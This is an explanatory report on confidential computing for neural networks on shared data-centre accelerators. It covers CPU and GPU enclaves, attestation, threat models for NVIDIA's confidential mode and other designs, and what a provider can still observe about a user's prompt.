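# Trusted execution environments for training and running neural networks on accelerators in shared data centres

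## Background: shared data centres, enclaves and accelerators

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a combination of hardware and firmware that sets aside a protected area on a processor, called an enclave, and lets others verify what runs inside it. Neither the machine's owners nor its other software, including the operating system, should be able to read or change what the enclave holds. Chip makers first built enclaves into general-purpose processors (CPUs). More recently, NVIDIA has added them to its GPUs, which do most of the computation in training and running neural networks. Companies that rent this hardware use enclaves to keep their models and their customers' data hidden from the operator and other renters.

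### The shared data centre

A tenant rents machines in a data centre and owns the job that runs on them, while the provider owns and operates the data centre. Many tenants run jobs in the same building at once, often on the same server. A program called the hypervisor lets them share a server by dividing it into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The hypervisor has more privileges than any tenant's operating system. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine.

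Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues describe a typical layout in *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale*. Each rack holds nodes, some built around CPUs and others around accelerators, which are processors designed for a narrow class of work. InfiniBand, a fast type of network, links the nodes within a rack, and optical switches link the racks. The provider's management software hands out machines, takes them back and monitors them. A tenant starts a job by submitting a manifest, a file that lists the kinds and amounts of hardware the job needs.

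The management software can affect a job's security without touching its data. Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing*, give the example of NVIDIA's A100, a GPU that the provider can split into partitions and later repartition to different sizes. They also warn that an attacker who controls the hypervisor could make a device unsafe after it has started in a safe state, by reconfiguring it or replacing its firmware.

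Accelerators include GPUs, reprogrammable chips called FPGAs, and chips designed specifically for neural networks, such as neural processing units (NPUs) and tensor processing units (TPUs). Papers on data centres that mix these devices often call them "domain-specific accelerators", or DSAs. Intel also uses "DSA" for its Data Streaming Accelerator, an engine inside its recent server CPUs that copies data from one part of memory to another. Kuper, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *A Quantitative Analysis and Guidelines of Data Streaming Accelerator*, trace that engine back to copying hardware that Intel introduced in 2006. Intel's DSA can also fill memory with a pattern, compare two regions and compute checksums, but it does not run neural networks.

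### How data moves through a job

A neural network consists largely of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The training data usually starts out on solid-state drives, where disk encryption can protect it. The CPU has to decrypt the data before using it, so the data is in plaintext in the CPU's memory. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the CPU then groups the examples into batches and sends them to the GPU over PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and the devices attached to it. The CPU also sends commands telling the GPU which pieces of code, called kernels, to run.

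Most of the copying happens by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes the CPU's memory without the CPU handling each byte. This saves a great deal of time, but it also means that a malicious or misconfigured device could read memory unrelated to its task, unless other hardware restricts which addresses it can access.

Once a batch is in the GPU's memory, the GPU runs it through the network (the forward pass), measures the error in the output and works backwards to find how each weight contributed to that error (the backward pass). The results are called gradients. If several GPUs share the job, they combine their gradients over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection between GPUs, and then every GPU updates its weights. From time to time, a copy of the weights travels back over PCIe and through CPU memory to storage, so the job can restart after a failure.

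Without protection, the training data and weights are readable in CPU memory, on the PCIe link and in GPU memory, and gradients cross NVLink unencrypted. Lee and colleagues point out that a curious or compromised provider with access to the hypervisor can easily inspect or steal the data and weights.

Inference, which means using a trained model to answer requests, follows a similar route. The weights first pass from storage through CPU memory and over PCIe into GPU memory, where they stay. This step alone is slow for large models. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cloud providers run language models, reports delays of tens of seconds to minutes for services that shut down when idle and must load everything again.

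A user's prompt then arrives over the network, normally encrypted. The CPU decrypts it, splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes these to the GPU. Noor and colleagues divide the rest of the work into two phases, prefill and decoding. During prefill, the GPU processes the whole prompt in parallel, at a speed limited by how fast it can calculate. During decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time. It has to read the model's weights again for each new token, so the speed of this phase is limited by how fast the GPU can read its memory.

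To avoid repeating work during decoding, the GPU stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in the key-value (KV) cache. The cache grows with the length of the conversation and the number of users served together, and the cache for a long document can take up tens of gigabytes. Some systems move part of it to CPU memory. The cache is computed from the prompt and can reveal it, and Noor and colleagues list leaks between tenants as one risk of sharing the cache.

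According to Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), an unprotected server exposes prompts, generated tokens, the KV cache and the weights as plaintext in CPU memory and on the links between chips during inference. GPU memory is no safer. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on model theft, says GPU makers have been reluctant to encrypt it because kernels need the weights in usable form on every pass.

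### Dividing a model among accelerators

Large networks rarely run on one accelerator. Engineers have several ways of dividing the work, and many jobs combine them.

In data parallelism, every GPU holds a complete copy of the model, which must therefore fit in its memory, and trains on a different share of the data. The GPUs then combine their gradients. Tensor parallelism splits the large matrices inside each layer across several GPUs, which compute their parts and merge the results. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers, and each GPU passes its output to the next. Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Different GPUs hold different experts, and each token is sent to the GPUs that hold the experts it needs. One model that Asad and Grunseid tested, MiniMax-M2.7,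 has about 229 billion weights but uses only about 6 billion per token.

These methods differ in how much the GPUs have to communicate. Data and tensor parallelism both rely heavily on all-reduce, an operation in which several accelerators add up their results and each receives the total. Lee and colleagues use three GPUs to illustrate ring all-reduce, the version that NVIDIA's communication library uses by default in data-parallel training. The table below adds numbers to their example. Each GPU starts with a gradient of three values and can send only to its neighbour: GPU 0 to GPU 1, GPU 1 to GPU 2, and GPU 2 back to GPU 0.

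| | GPU 0 | GPU 1 | GPU 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 100, 200, 300 |
| After step 1 | 1, 2, 303 | 11, 20, 30 | 100, 220, 300 |
| After step 2 | 1, 222, 303 | 11, 20, 333 | 111, 220, 300 |
| After step 3 | 111, 222, 303 | 11, 222, 333 | 111, 220, 333 |
| After step 4 | 111, 222, 333 | 111, 222, 333 | 111, 222, 333 |

In step 1, GPU 0 sends its first value, GPU 1 its second and GPU 2 its third, and each receiver adds the incoming value to its own value in the same position. In step 2, they pass these partial sums along, so each GPU ends up with one finished total. Lee and colleagues call these two steps scatter-reduce. Steps 3 and 4, the all-gather, only copy the finished totals around the ring. With *N* GPUs the operation takes 2(*N* − 1) steps, so eight GPUs need fourteen. In every step, each GPU sends one message and receives another over a link that an attacker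 might be watching. A real gradient has billions of values, and the GPUs repeat the exchange in every training step.

### Data in use and the vocabulary of enclaves

The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry group behind much of the standard terminology, distinguishes data at rest (in storage), in transit (on a network) and in use (during processing) in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). Data at rest and in transit are routinely encrypted, but this does not protect data in use. An ordinary processor has to decrypt data to compute with it, which leaves a decrypted copy in memory where the hypervisor can reach it.

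Homomorphic encryption allows computation directly on encrypted data. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik et al., 2025) rules it out for language models, citing slowdowns of up to 10,000 times. It also gives no assurance by itself that the provider ran the right program. In a TEE, the processor instead works on plaintext inside an area that outsiders should be unable to open. The Consortium requires a TEE to prevent unauthorized parties from seeing or altering the data and from altering the code. It also requires the TEE to be based in hardware, because any layer of software is only as secure as the layers beneath it, and the provider controls those layers in a rented machine.

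The two main kinds of CPU enclave differ in how much they protect. Intel's older design, SGX, protects a single program. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine with its own operating system, called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). Existing software runs in a CVM with little or no change, but the tenant has to trust far more code than with SGX. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) note in *EnclaveX* that an administrator of Kubernetes, a widely used system for deploying software across many servers, may be able to open a session with full privileges inside a tenant's CVM.

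The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware, firmware and software. Designers try to keep it small because a flaw in any part of it can undo the protection.

The root of trust is at the bottom of the TCB, and the tenant must accept it as sound because nothing beneath it can check it. The National Academies' *Appendix D* (2025), a glossary of computer security, describes it as a small component that measures the machine's software and firmware and usually holds long-term secrets. On a processor with a TEE, these secrets normally include a signing key that traces back to the manufacturer.

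In attestation, the hardware takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the code it has loaded and uses that key to sign a report containing the fingerprint. A remote party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprint with the value it expects. If both checks pass, the tenant can send the enclave the keys that decrypt its data. Without attestation, a provider could run an ordinary virtual machine and claim it was an enclave.

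Data that leaves an enclave, for example on its way to a GPU, needs authenticated encryption, which hides the data and lets the receiver detect any alteration. The usual method is AES-GCM. The sender encrypts the message with a secret key and attaches a short tag that depends on both the key and the encrypted message. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags do not match.

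### Why a CPU enclave is not enough

The simplest way to protect a neural network is to run all of it inside a CPU enclave, without an accelerator. This works for small models. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama2, a family of language models from Meta, in enclaves on Intel servers. With the 7-billion-weight version on one processor, the enclaves lowered throughput by about 5 to 11% compared with the same machine unprotected. Each token still took less than 200 milliseconds, which is roughly reading speed.

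The 70-billion-weight version missed that target even with two processors. This was partly a software problem, because Intel's TDX ignored instructions about which processor's memory to use, and data had to cross between the two more often than necessary. But better software probably would not have been enough. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, and reading all of it every 200 milliseconds requires 700 gigabytes per second. The server's sixteen memory modules can deliver at most about 614. Storing each weight in one byte would halve the requirement, though larger models would soon cancel the saving. A data-centre GPU has memory that is several times faster, and it can do far more calculations per second, which matters for prefill and even more for training.

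Faster hardware can cost more per token. Chrapek and colleagues found that at small batch sizes, a rented H100 GPU in confidential mode, the setting that turns it into an enclave, cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU enclave running the 7-billion-weight model. The difference disappeared at a batch size of 128, or at smaller batch sizes when prompts were longer.

Anyone working with large models needs the accelerator to be part of the protected system, but many accelerators were not built for that. When Dhar and colleagues described their mixed data centre, most server CPUs and a few GPUs, such as the H100, could create enclaves, but most other GPUs, NPUs and FPGAs could not. A tenant who needed one of the accelerators without enclaves had to run the job unprotected or accept the slower speed of a CPU.

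## Threat models: who is trusted and what is left out

A threat model sets out whom a system's designers trust, what they assume attackers can do, and which attacks they do not try to stop. Two accelerators sold as "confidential" can differ on all three points. Before renting one, a tenant needs to know whether its designers considered the attack the tenant is worried about.

### The parties and their secrets

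*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, names three parties to inference. The model owner trained or adapted the model and wants to keep its weights and architecture secret. The data owner, usually the person or company sending prompts, wants to keep the prompts and answers secret. The provider wants to host the service while assuring the other two that it cannot read the model or the data.

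An organisation that owns both the model and the data, such as a hospital running its own model on rented GPUs, mainly has to worry about the provider. When a company offers its model to the public, the company is the tenant, but its users own the data and may not trust the company or the provider. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend giving users a way to check which program handles their data and whether it saves or logs anything. Without one, users have to rely on what the model owner tells them.

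Training can involve more parties. ITX is an experimental design that adds enclaves to Graphcore's IPU accelerator. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes how several data owners could use ITX to train a model together without showing their data to each other or to the model's developer. They agree in advance on who will receive the finished model.

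Other tenants in the data centre want the same protection for their own jobs, and any of them could be an attacker. The provider also has reason to be wary of tenants. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) say in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that NVIDIA works with cloud companies to stop a malicious customer from leaving a GPU damaged or unusable for the next customer.

The chip maker takes no part in the job but has its own secrets, chiefly its signing keys and the workings of its firmware. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), NVIDIA began encrypting GPU firmware several generations ago to make it harder for attackers to search for flaws. The encryption also keeps tenants from examining firmware they depend on.

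### What attackers can do

Most designers assume an attacker who controls all the software outside the enclave. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an outside study of NVIDIA's confidential mode, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) assume the attacker controls the boot firmware, the operating system, the hypervisor and any attached devices. Such an attacker can replace a GPU's firmware or move the GPU from one confidential virtual machine to another. The attacker can also get in through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to run a server remotely. It can control the server's power, update its firmware and show its screen.

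*SoK*, a survey of 51 designs for accelerator enclaves by Wang, Huang and colleagues, sorts attacks by target and timing. While a job waits in CPU memory, a malicious operating system or hypervisor can try to read it or replace its inputs. It can also alter the page tables, which map a program's addresses to physical memory, or interfere with the accelerator's driver to reorder, repeat or skip kernels. Once the job has moved to the accelerator, the host can try to change the device's control registers. It can also send the job to a fake device, such as a program imitating an accelerator, and watch it run there. Several of these attacks would give the tenant a wrong result without the attacker reading any data.

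Dhar and colleagues warn that the provider's management software could also do harm by assigning the same memory to two tenants or turning off a device's protection during a sensitive computation. A hostile tenant whose job shares an accelerator with the victim's could monitor that job or try to reach its memory. NVIDIA and Graphcore avoid this problem by not letting tenants share an accelerator. Each NVIDIA GPU belongs to one virtual machine at a time in the confidential modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, and a Graphcore ITX enclave takes up a whole IPU.

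An attacker inside the building could also place a bus analyser between a CPU and a GPU to record everything that passes between them. Engineers commonly use these devices to debug new hardware. The attacker could plug in a malicious device or replace a network switch. NVIDIA promises protection against "basic" physical attacks, such as tapping PCIe or the wires to the CPU's memory, but not against "sophisticated" ones. One example from Gu and colleagues is opening a chip's package to probe the wiring or memory inside, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

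### Four threat models compared

NVIDIA's confidential mode and ITX both build the enclave into the accelerator. The other two designs in the table protect ordinary accelerators by placing a separate trusted device, called a security controller, between them and the rest of the data centre. Zhu, Hou and colleagues proposed the earlier one, HETEE, in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2019), and Dhar and colleagues published the other in 2024.

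| Design | Trusted | Physical attack | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's confidential mode | The GPU package, including its memory; NVIDIA's firmware; the CPU's enclave hardware; the tenant's CVM and the GPU driver in it | Covered for taps on PCIe and CPU memory; for NVLink, depends on the GPU | Sophisticated physical attacks; denial of service |
| HETEE | The security controller and its software; the accelerators' firmware, for resets | Covered only if a tamper-resistant box holds the controller and accelerators | Power and electromagnetic analysis; deliberately induced faults; code-breaking; denial of service |
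| ITX | The chip designers; the IPU and its security chip; links on the board and between IPUs; the training script and compiler | Covered for host memory and PCIe, but not for links on the board or between IPUs | Most side channels, including timing and power; physical probes on the IPU |
| Dhar and colleagues | Makers of devices with enclaves; those devices' firmware, once verified; the security controller; the code in the enclaves | Covered for buses, networks and plugged-in devices; accelerators without enclaves need a physical barrier | Side channels; denial of service; hardware trojans; Iago attacks |

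Physical protection on NVIDIA's GPUs depends on the generation. Nertney's 2023 paper on the H100 listed NVLink tapping as a threat and said that everything entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted. The 2025 paper describes an eight-GPU mode for Hopper, the H100's generation, in which data crosses NVLink unencrypted. One tenant gets all eight GPUs, so no other tenant is on those links, but someone with a probe might still read the data. NVIDIA added NVLink encryption in the next generation, Blackwell.

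Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in ITX. Their prototype does not encrypt traffic between IPUs, and its security chip is separate from the IPU, so an attacker could tap the wires between the two chips. They say later chips could fix both problems.

HETEE's TCB includes the accelerator's firmware, although Zhu and colleagues call the security controller the only unit that has to be trusted. HETEE also runs ordinary, unprotected jobs on the same accelerators and resets them before secure work begins. Zhu and colleagues assume that the firmware will carry out the reset command and clear every cache and memory. If it did not, code left by an earlier user could survive into the next tenant's job.

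The designs also differ in how far they rely on the CPU. NVIDIA's confidential mode needs a CVM, which holds the tenant's data before it goes to the GPU and fully controls the GPU's configuration. Gu and colleagues conclude that breaking into the CVM effectively defeats the GPU's protection. ITX can run a training job without a CPU enclave. The parties prepare and encrypt the program and data beforehand on machines they trust, and the rented CPU only passes along data that it cannot read.

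### The standard exclusions

A side channel is a by-product of a computation that reveals information about it, such as its running time, the chip's power draw or the memory addresses it uses. Designers who exclude side channels from their threat models often still block some of them. In confidential mode, NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters, which could reveal what the GPU is doing, and lets the management controller see only anonymous data on the card's health. Lee and colleagues nevertheless treat side channels as outside NVIDIA's threat model. Vaswani and colleagues exclude timing and power analysis but try to hide memory access patterns. Zhu and colleagues say HETEE exposes only a job's total computing time and the intervals between uploads of encrypted data. They left a thorough analysis of such leaks for later work.

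Denial of service means preventing a job from running. No enclave can rule this out, because the provider can always cut the power or disconnect the network, but doing so should not expose any data. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the hypervisor cannot reach the encryption keys, which the hardware destroys when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets.

A hardware trojan is a malicious circuit added to a chip during its design or manufacture. Attestation would probably not reveal it, since the altered chip could still hold a genuine key and report the expected fingerprints. Vaswani and colleagues address a related threat, in which attackers control the factory once the chip's design is final, including the stage when manufacturers normally install firmware and keys. Each of their ITX devices therefore generates its own secret, which even the manufacturer never sees. This guards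 against key theft at the factory, but they still trust the finished chips, so a trojan in one could defeat the design.

In an Iago attack, a hostile operating system returns answers that look normal but are wrong when a program requests a service such as memory. For example, an enclave might request an empty block of memory to hold incoming data. The operating system could return the address of a block that already holds the enclave's keys, and the enclave would overwrite them unless it checked the address. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the host gives a false address for a job's page table, so the enclave protects the wrong region of memory. They find that a trusted layer at the level of the hypervisor can stop some of these attacks by checking what the host sends. A CVM has its own operating system, so it relies on the host for less than an SGX program does, but it still needs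 the host's help to reach devices.

### Why trust moves to the chip maker

A tenant using an enclave no longer has to trust the provider with readable data, but has to trust the chip maker to secure the firmware and identity keys as well as build a working processor. Nertney explains that NVIDIA writes and signs all the firmware that runs on an H100. NVIDIA also burns a private identity key into each chip during manufacture and keeps the matching public key. Nertney says NVIDIA destroys every other copy of the private key, but tenants cannot verify this.

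The tenant also relies on NVIDIA for evidence that a GPU is sound. Gu and colleagues describe how the program that checks an attestation report queries an NVIDIA service to see whether any of the GPU's certificates have been revoked, then compares the firmware's fingerprints with a list that NVIDIA publishes. If NVIDIA approved a firmware version with a serious flaw, a GPU running it would pass every check until NVIDIA changed the list or revoked a certificate.

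Outsiders can only partly inspect what they are trusting. Most of the software behind confidential mode is closed and NVIDIA has documented little of it, so Gu and colleagues had to work out what it does by intercepting messages between the driver and the GPU and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents. They could not determine which of the GPU's internal processors turns on confidential mode and signs the attestation report, because an NVIDIA talk conflicts with the company's patents. They point out that the uncertainty does not affect security, since both candidates are inside the trusted area.

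Even so, most tenants are better off. A provider's staff have access to the server every day, while the chip maker normally has none. A dishonest technician would need a flaw in the hardware or firmware, a stolen key, or an attack the designers left out of the threat model.

Tenants using several GPUs still have to trust the software that the provider runs to configure the switches between them. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested servers with eight B300 (Blackwell) GPUs, which a provider can divide among several tenants. A tenant can verify the CPU enclave and check that each GPU is in confidential mode, but attestation does not yet cover the switch-configuration software or the routes it has set up.

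### What an enclave does not promise

A tenant can use attestation to check which code an enclave has loaded, but that code may still have flaws. Dhar and colleagues criticise HETEE on these grounds, because it can ensure that a machine starts with a signed operating system but not that the operating system is free of vulnerabilities. Similarly, if a chatbot's software has a bug that mixes up two users' conversations, running it inside an enclave will not fix the bug.

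Someone therefore has to read the code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that defines five levels of security for model weights. The top two are meant to withstand attackers as capable as leading state-backed groups, and they require the enclave's code to be fixed in advance, audited and signed, and the enclave to resist physical attack. A model owner aiming for those levels may find NVIDIA's "basic" physical protection insufficient, since a capable state could probably afford to open a few chips.

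In ITX, Vaswani and colleagues assume that the training script is trustworthy. When several parties train a model together, each can review the script, compile it and confirm that it gets the same program as the others. The enclave then guarantees that the trained model is bit-for-bit identical to the one that training would have produced without an attacker. This guarantee does not cover the quality of the data, so if one party supplies misleading examples, the enclave will still train a bad model.

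An enclave also cannot make a model's answers safe to release. Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data, and a user who asks the right question may get one back. The enclave encrypts that answer and delivers it like any other. A user can also send many prompts and train an imitation on the answers, without access to the original weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list protection against model extraction as a separate requirement for model owners. They also warn that a carelessly stored backup of the weights can undo the enclave's protection.

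### Example: one prompt on a rented GPU

Suppose a company runs a chatbot with 7 billion weights on a rented CVM with one H100 in confidential mode, and a user sends it a 500-word question. The provider controls the hypervisor and the network and wants to learn what it can. Gu and colleagues tested a similar machine, and their findings cover some of the stages below. The rest follows from how encryption, networks and language models work.

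The provider can guess the size of the model before the question arrives. When the service starts, it loads the model onto the GPU through a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory outside the enclave. The CVM encrypts the weights first, but AES-GCM does not hide the length of a message. The provider sees about 14 gigabytes pass through the buffer, which at two bytes per weight suggests a model with about 7 billion weights.

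The question crosses the provider's network in encrypted form, but the provider can still see the sender's network address, the time and the size of the message. The size, about 3 kilobytes, suggests a question of roughly 500 words. To keep the text secret, the company has to decrypt it inside the CVM. If the provider's ordinary web gateway decrypted it instead, the provider could read the question there.

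The hypervisor cannot read the question while the confidential virtual machine (CVM) turns it into tokens. However, the hypervisor schedules the CVM's processor time, so it can observe when the CVM is busy and for how long.

The tokens pass to the GPU through the bounce buffer in encrypted form, but the provider can see when each transfer happens and roughly how large it is. Gu and colleagues examined the channel that NVIDIA's driver uses to manage the GPU. The contents of its commands were encrypted, but most of the accompanying information was not, so a host could follow the progress of each call. Transfers of 4,096 bytes also took noticeably longer than small ones, so timing alone could reveal a transfer's size. The researchers could not determine how well NVIDIA protects the path that carries users' data and kernels, because that software is closed-source.

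**The GPU processes the question.** The weights, the tokens and the KV cache are in plaintext in the GPU's memory, where the hardware blocks the host from reading them. The provider can still measure the server's electricity use and the delay before the answer begins, which is generally longer for a longer question. If the model were spread across eight H100s, the GPUs would also exchange unencrypted intermediate results over NVLink. Asad and Grunseid report that Blackwell GPUs encrypt these results.

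In a typical service, the GPU sends each token of the answer to the CPU in a small encrypted transfer, so the provider could estimate the answer's length by counting transfers. This is harder when the GPU is serving many users at once, because one transfer can carry tokens for all of them. If the chatbot sends its answer to the user piece by piece, the size and timing of the network packets reveal more, including roughly how long each piece is.

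When the service frees memory, the driver tells the GPU to erase it. Gu and colleagues found that the driver signs these commands but does not encrypt them, so the provider can tell when the GPU is erasing memory, but not what was in it.

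## Enclaves on the CPU and on the accelerator

A job on an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode runs in two enclaves. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) on the CPU holds the tenant's operating system, software and keys. The enclave on the GPU holds the weights and does most of the computing. Researchers have proposed designs that drop the CPU enclave or change how the two enclaves work together.

### How a CPU isolates a virtual machine

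Intel introduced SGX in 2015 to protect individual programs. It encrypts data that the processor writes to a reserved region of memory. The first versions reserved only 128 megabytes for all the enclaves on a machine, too little for most neural networks. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) under Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP can use most of the server's memory.

As Gu and colleagues describe, the processor gives each CVM its own temporary encryption key. An AES engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts the CVM's data when writing it to the memory modules and decrypts it when reading it back. The hypervisor never has the key, so copying the contents of the memory modules yields only encrypted data.

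Encryption alone does not stop the hypervisor from rearranging memory. The hypervisor normally maps each address that a virtual machine uses to a physical page of memory, usually 4 kilobytes in size. A malicious hypervisor could swap two of a CVM's pages, so that the program reads unrelated data where it expected its own weights.

SEV-SNP prevents this with a table that records which virtual machine owns each physical page and the address where the page should appear in that machine's memory. The processor checks the table when software accesses memory, blocks the hypervisor from writing to a CVM's pages, and raises an error if a page appears at the wrong address. In TDX, a small program signed by Intel controls the page assignments, and the hypervisor must go through it to add or remove a page. Nertney and Mandakolathur say NVIDIA's GPUs also work with AMD's older SEV, but they recommend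 SEV-SNP because it guards against attacks on memory integrity.

According to Asad and Grunseid, the hardware detects any attempt to replay, corrupt or remap a CVM's memory. This fairly describes TDX's protection against hostile software, but someone with equipment on the memory wires could record an encrypted block and later put it back at the same address. The processor needs a counter for every block to detect that. The original SGX kept such counters, but TDX and SEV-SNP do not.

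### What the CPU enclave does in a neural-network job

The CVM runs the machine-learning framework, such as PyTorch, along with NVIDIA's CUDA libraries and the GPU driver. It also receives the keys to the tenant's data and prepares the batches for training. The framework selects the kernels for the GPU to run, and the driver sends the commands. When the GPU finishes a task or hits an error, it signals the driver, and the CVM determines the next step.

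By default, no device can read a CVM's private memory. The CVM marks some pages as shared, and the processor lets the GPU reach only those. The driver therefore encrypts data before placing it in a bounce buffer in the shared pages. Disk and network traffic leaves the CVM in a similar way, after the tenant's software encrypts it.

NVIDIA's design includes the driver in the trusted computing base because the driver controls what the GPU runs and where the data goes. Of the 51 designs Wang and colleagues surveyed, 23 put the accelerator's driver inside a CPU enclave, 19 protect only the tenant's own program in one, and nine use no CPU enclave. The researchers explain that a driver can allocate memory and schedule work without seeing the data, provided the data stays encrypted. Leaving the driver outside the enclave gives the tenant less code to trust, but the accelerator then has to check more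 of the driver's instructions.

### How an NVIDIA GPU becomes an enclave

NVIDIA's confidential mode grew out of a feature for protecting films. Its GPUs could set aside an area of memory for decrypted video, and any engine that read from that area could not write outside it, except for the display engine. NVIDIA first tried adapting this for confidential computing on Ampere, the generation before Hopper. That version could keep data secret, but not code, and it could not stop an attacker from altering either. The H100, a Hopper GPU, added the missing protections.

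The provider turns on confidential mode by changing a setting stored on the card. The change takes effect at the next reset, which also clears the GPU's memory. The tenant can confirm the setting through attestation.

The GPU then checks its own firmware. Gu and colleagues traced this process on an H100 by modifying the open parts of NVIDIA's driver. A small processor called the Foundation Security Processor starts first, followed by the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the rest of the GPU and whose firmware comes with the driver. The driver places two files in unprotected memory, a small loader and the main GSP firmware, and gives the Foundation Security Processor the location of the loader. The Foundation Security Processor copies the loader into the GPU and checks NVIDIA's signature before the loader runs. The loader then copies and checks the main firmware. A hostile host could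 corrupt the files while they are in its memory, but the GPU would not run the corrupted files.

The host can normally read and write the GPU's memory and control registers as if they were part of its own memory. In confidential mode, a firewall on the PCIe connection blocks the host from the protected region of GPU memory and from most registers. Another firewall, on NVLink, blocks other GPUs from the protected region.

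Gu and colleagues tested the register firewall by acting as a hostile host and reading the entire 16-megabyte register space in about 4.2 million four-byte reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, 1,042 (0.02%) returned some other value, and the rest returned errors. This is strong evidence that the firewall hides most registers. The test did not show what an attacker could learn from the 1,042 exceptions, because NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do. The researchers have asked NVIDIA to explain why those registers need to stay accessible.

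Next, the driver and the GSP set up a secure session. They use a key exchange to arrive at the same secret without sending it, then derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys on an H100. If the driver shuts down, it loses the keys, and the GPU must reset and clear its memory before starting a new session. NVIDIA therefore tells tenants to run a background program that keeps the driver loaded. The driver also blocks all work until the tenant, or software acting for the tenant, has checked the GPU's attestation report and marked the GPU as ready.

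The GPU can now run kernels. Its copy engines fetch encrypted weights, data and code from the bounce buffer, then decrypt and check them on the way into protected memory. A security processor called SEC2 checks the signatures on certain commands before the GPU runs them. The cores compute on plaintext, so calculations inside the GPU run at normal speed. Once a core has accessed protected memory, the GPU blocks it from accessing anything outside that memory. Only the copy engines can move results out, and they encrypt the results first. Part of this account is based on Gu and colleagues' reading of NVIDIA's patents.

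Most existing programs run in confidential mode without changes, but the release notes for NVIDIA's confidential computing software list dozens of functions that do not work in that mode (NVIDIA, 2025). Programs cannot give the GPU direct access to ordinary CPU memory, and network cards cannot write straight into GPU memory, as they often do in large training clusters. NVIDIA offers a developer mode that keeps the encryption but turns the performance counters back on so that programmers can find slow code. A GPU in developer mode fails attestation, which prevents a provider from quietly using it for real work.

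During a job, SEC2 erases freed memory when the driver commands it. Gu and colleagues found that the completion signal is unprotected, so a hostile host could tamper with it. The damage would probably be limited, because a single tenant has the whole GPU and any leftover data would be the tenant's own. When the job ends, the GPU clears its memory before the host can read it again.

Blackwell GPUs follow broadly the same steps. In August 2025, NVIDIA's software for the B200, a Blackwell GPU for data centres, allowed only one GPU per CVM, a limit NVIDIA called temporary. Asad and Grunseid have since tested Blackwell with several GPUs per CVM. NVIDIA's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* describes an extension to a whole rack with Vera Rubin NVL72, the generation after Blackwell.

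### Does NVIDIA encrypt GPU memory?

Published accounts disagree about whether NVIDIA encrypts the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) of its data-centre GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues say the H100 leaves it unprotected but the B100, a Blackwell GPU, encrypts it. *CloakLM* says that neither generation encrypts it and that both rely on access control. A 2024 survey, *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, found it unclear whether the H100 encrypts its HBM.

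The H100 does not encrypt the data in its memory. *PipeLLM* (2024) describes how the copy engine decrypts incoming data and writes plaintext to GPU memory. The hardware could still encrypt the data again on its way to the memory chips, as a CPU does for a CVM, but NVIDIA decided against this. NVIDIA considers HBM safe from common physical attack tools because the memory is inside the same package as the GPU.

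NVIDIA's documents suggest that the B200 does not encrypt its memory either. The August 2025 release notes cover two Blackwell products, the RTX PRO 6000 server card and the B200. NVIDIA says the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts its traffic with external memory, but for the B200 it mentions only encrypted transfers between the GPU and the CVM. Nertney and Mandakolathur present NVLink encryption and an optional faster method of encrypting PCIe traffic as improvements in Blackwell, but they do not mention HBM encryption. Chrapek and colleagues could not test a B100 because no cloud company yet offered one in confidential mode. Most likely, *CloakLM* is right about the large data-centre GPUs and memory encryption is limited to cards with external memory.

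This split makes sense given where the memory is. The RTX PRO 6000 uses GDDR memory, which consists of separate chips soldered to the board around the GPU. Wang and colleagues consider such chips vulnerable to probing but see little physical threat to HBM. *CloakLM* also considers speed. Encryption is practical at the lower speed of the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory is about a fifth as fast as the B200's.

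The difference matters to a tenant mainly if an attacker can open the GPU's package. Encryption would do little against an attacker who used a flaw in the GPU's firmware to read memory through the GPU, because the hardware would decrypt the data on request.

### Where designers put the controls

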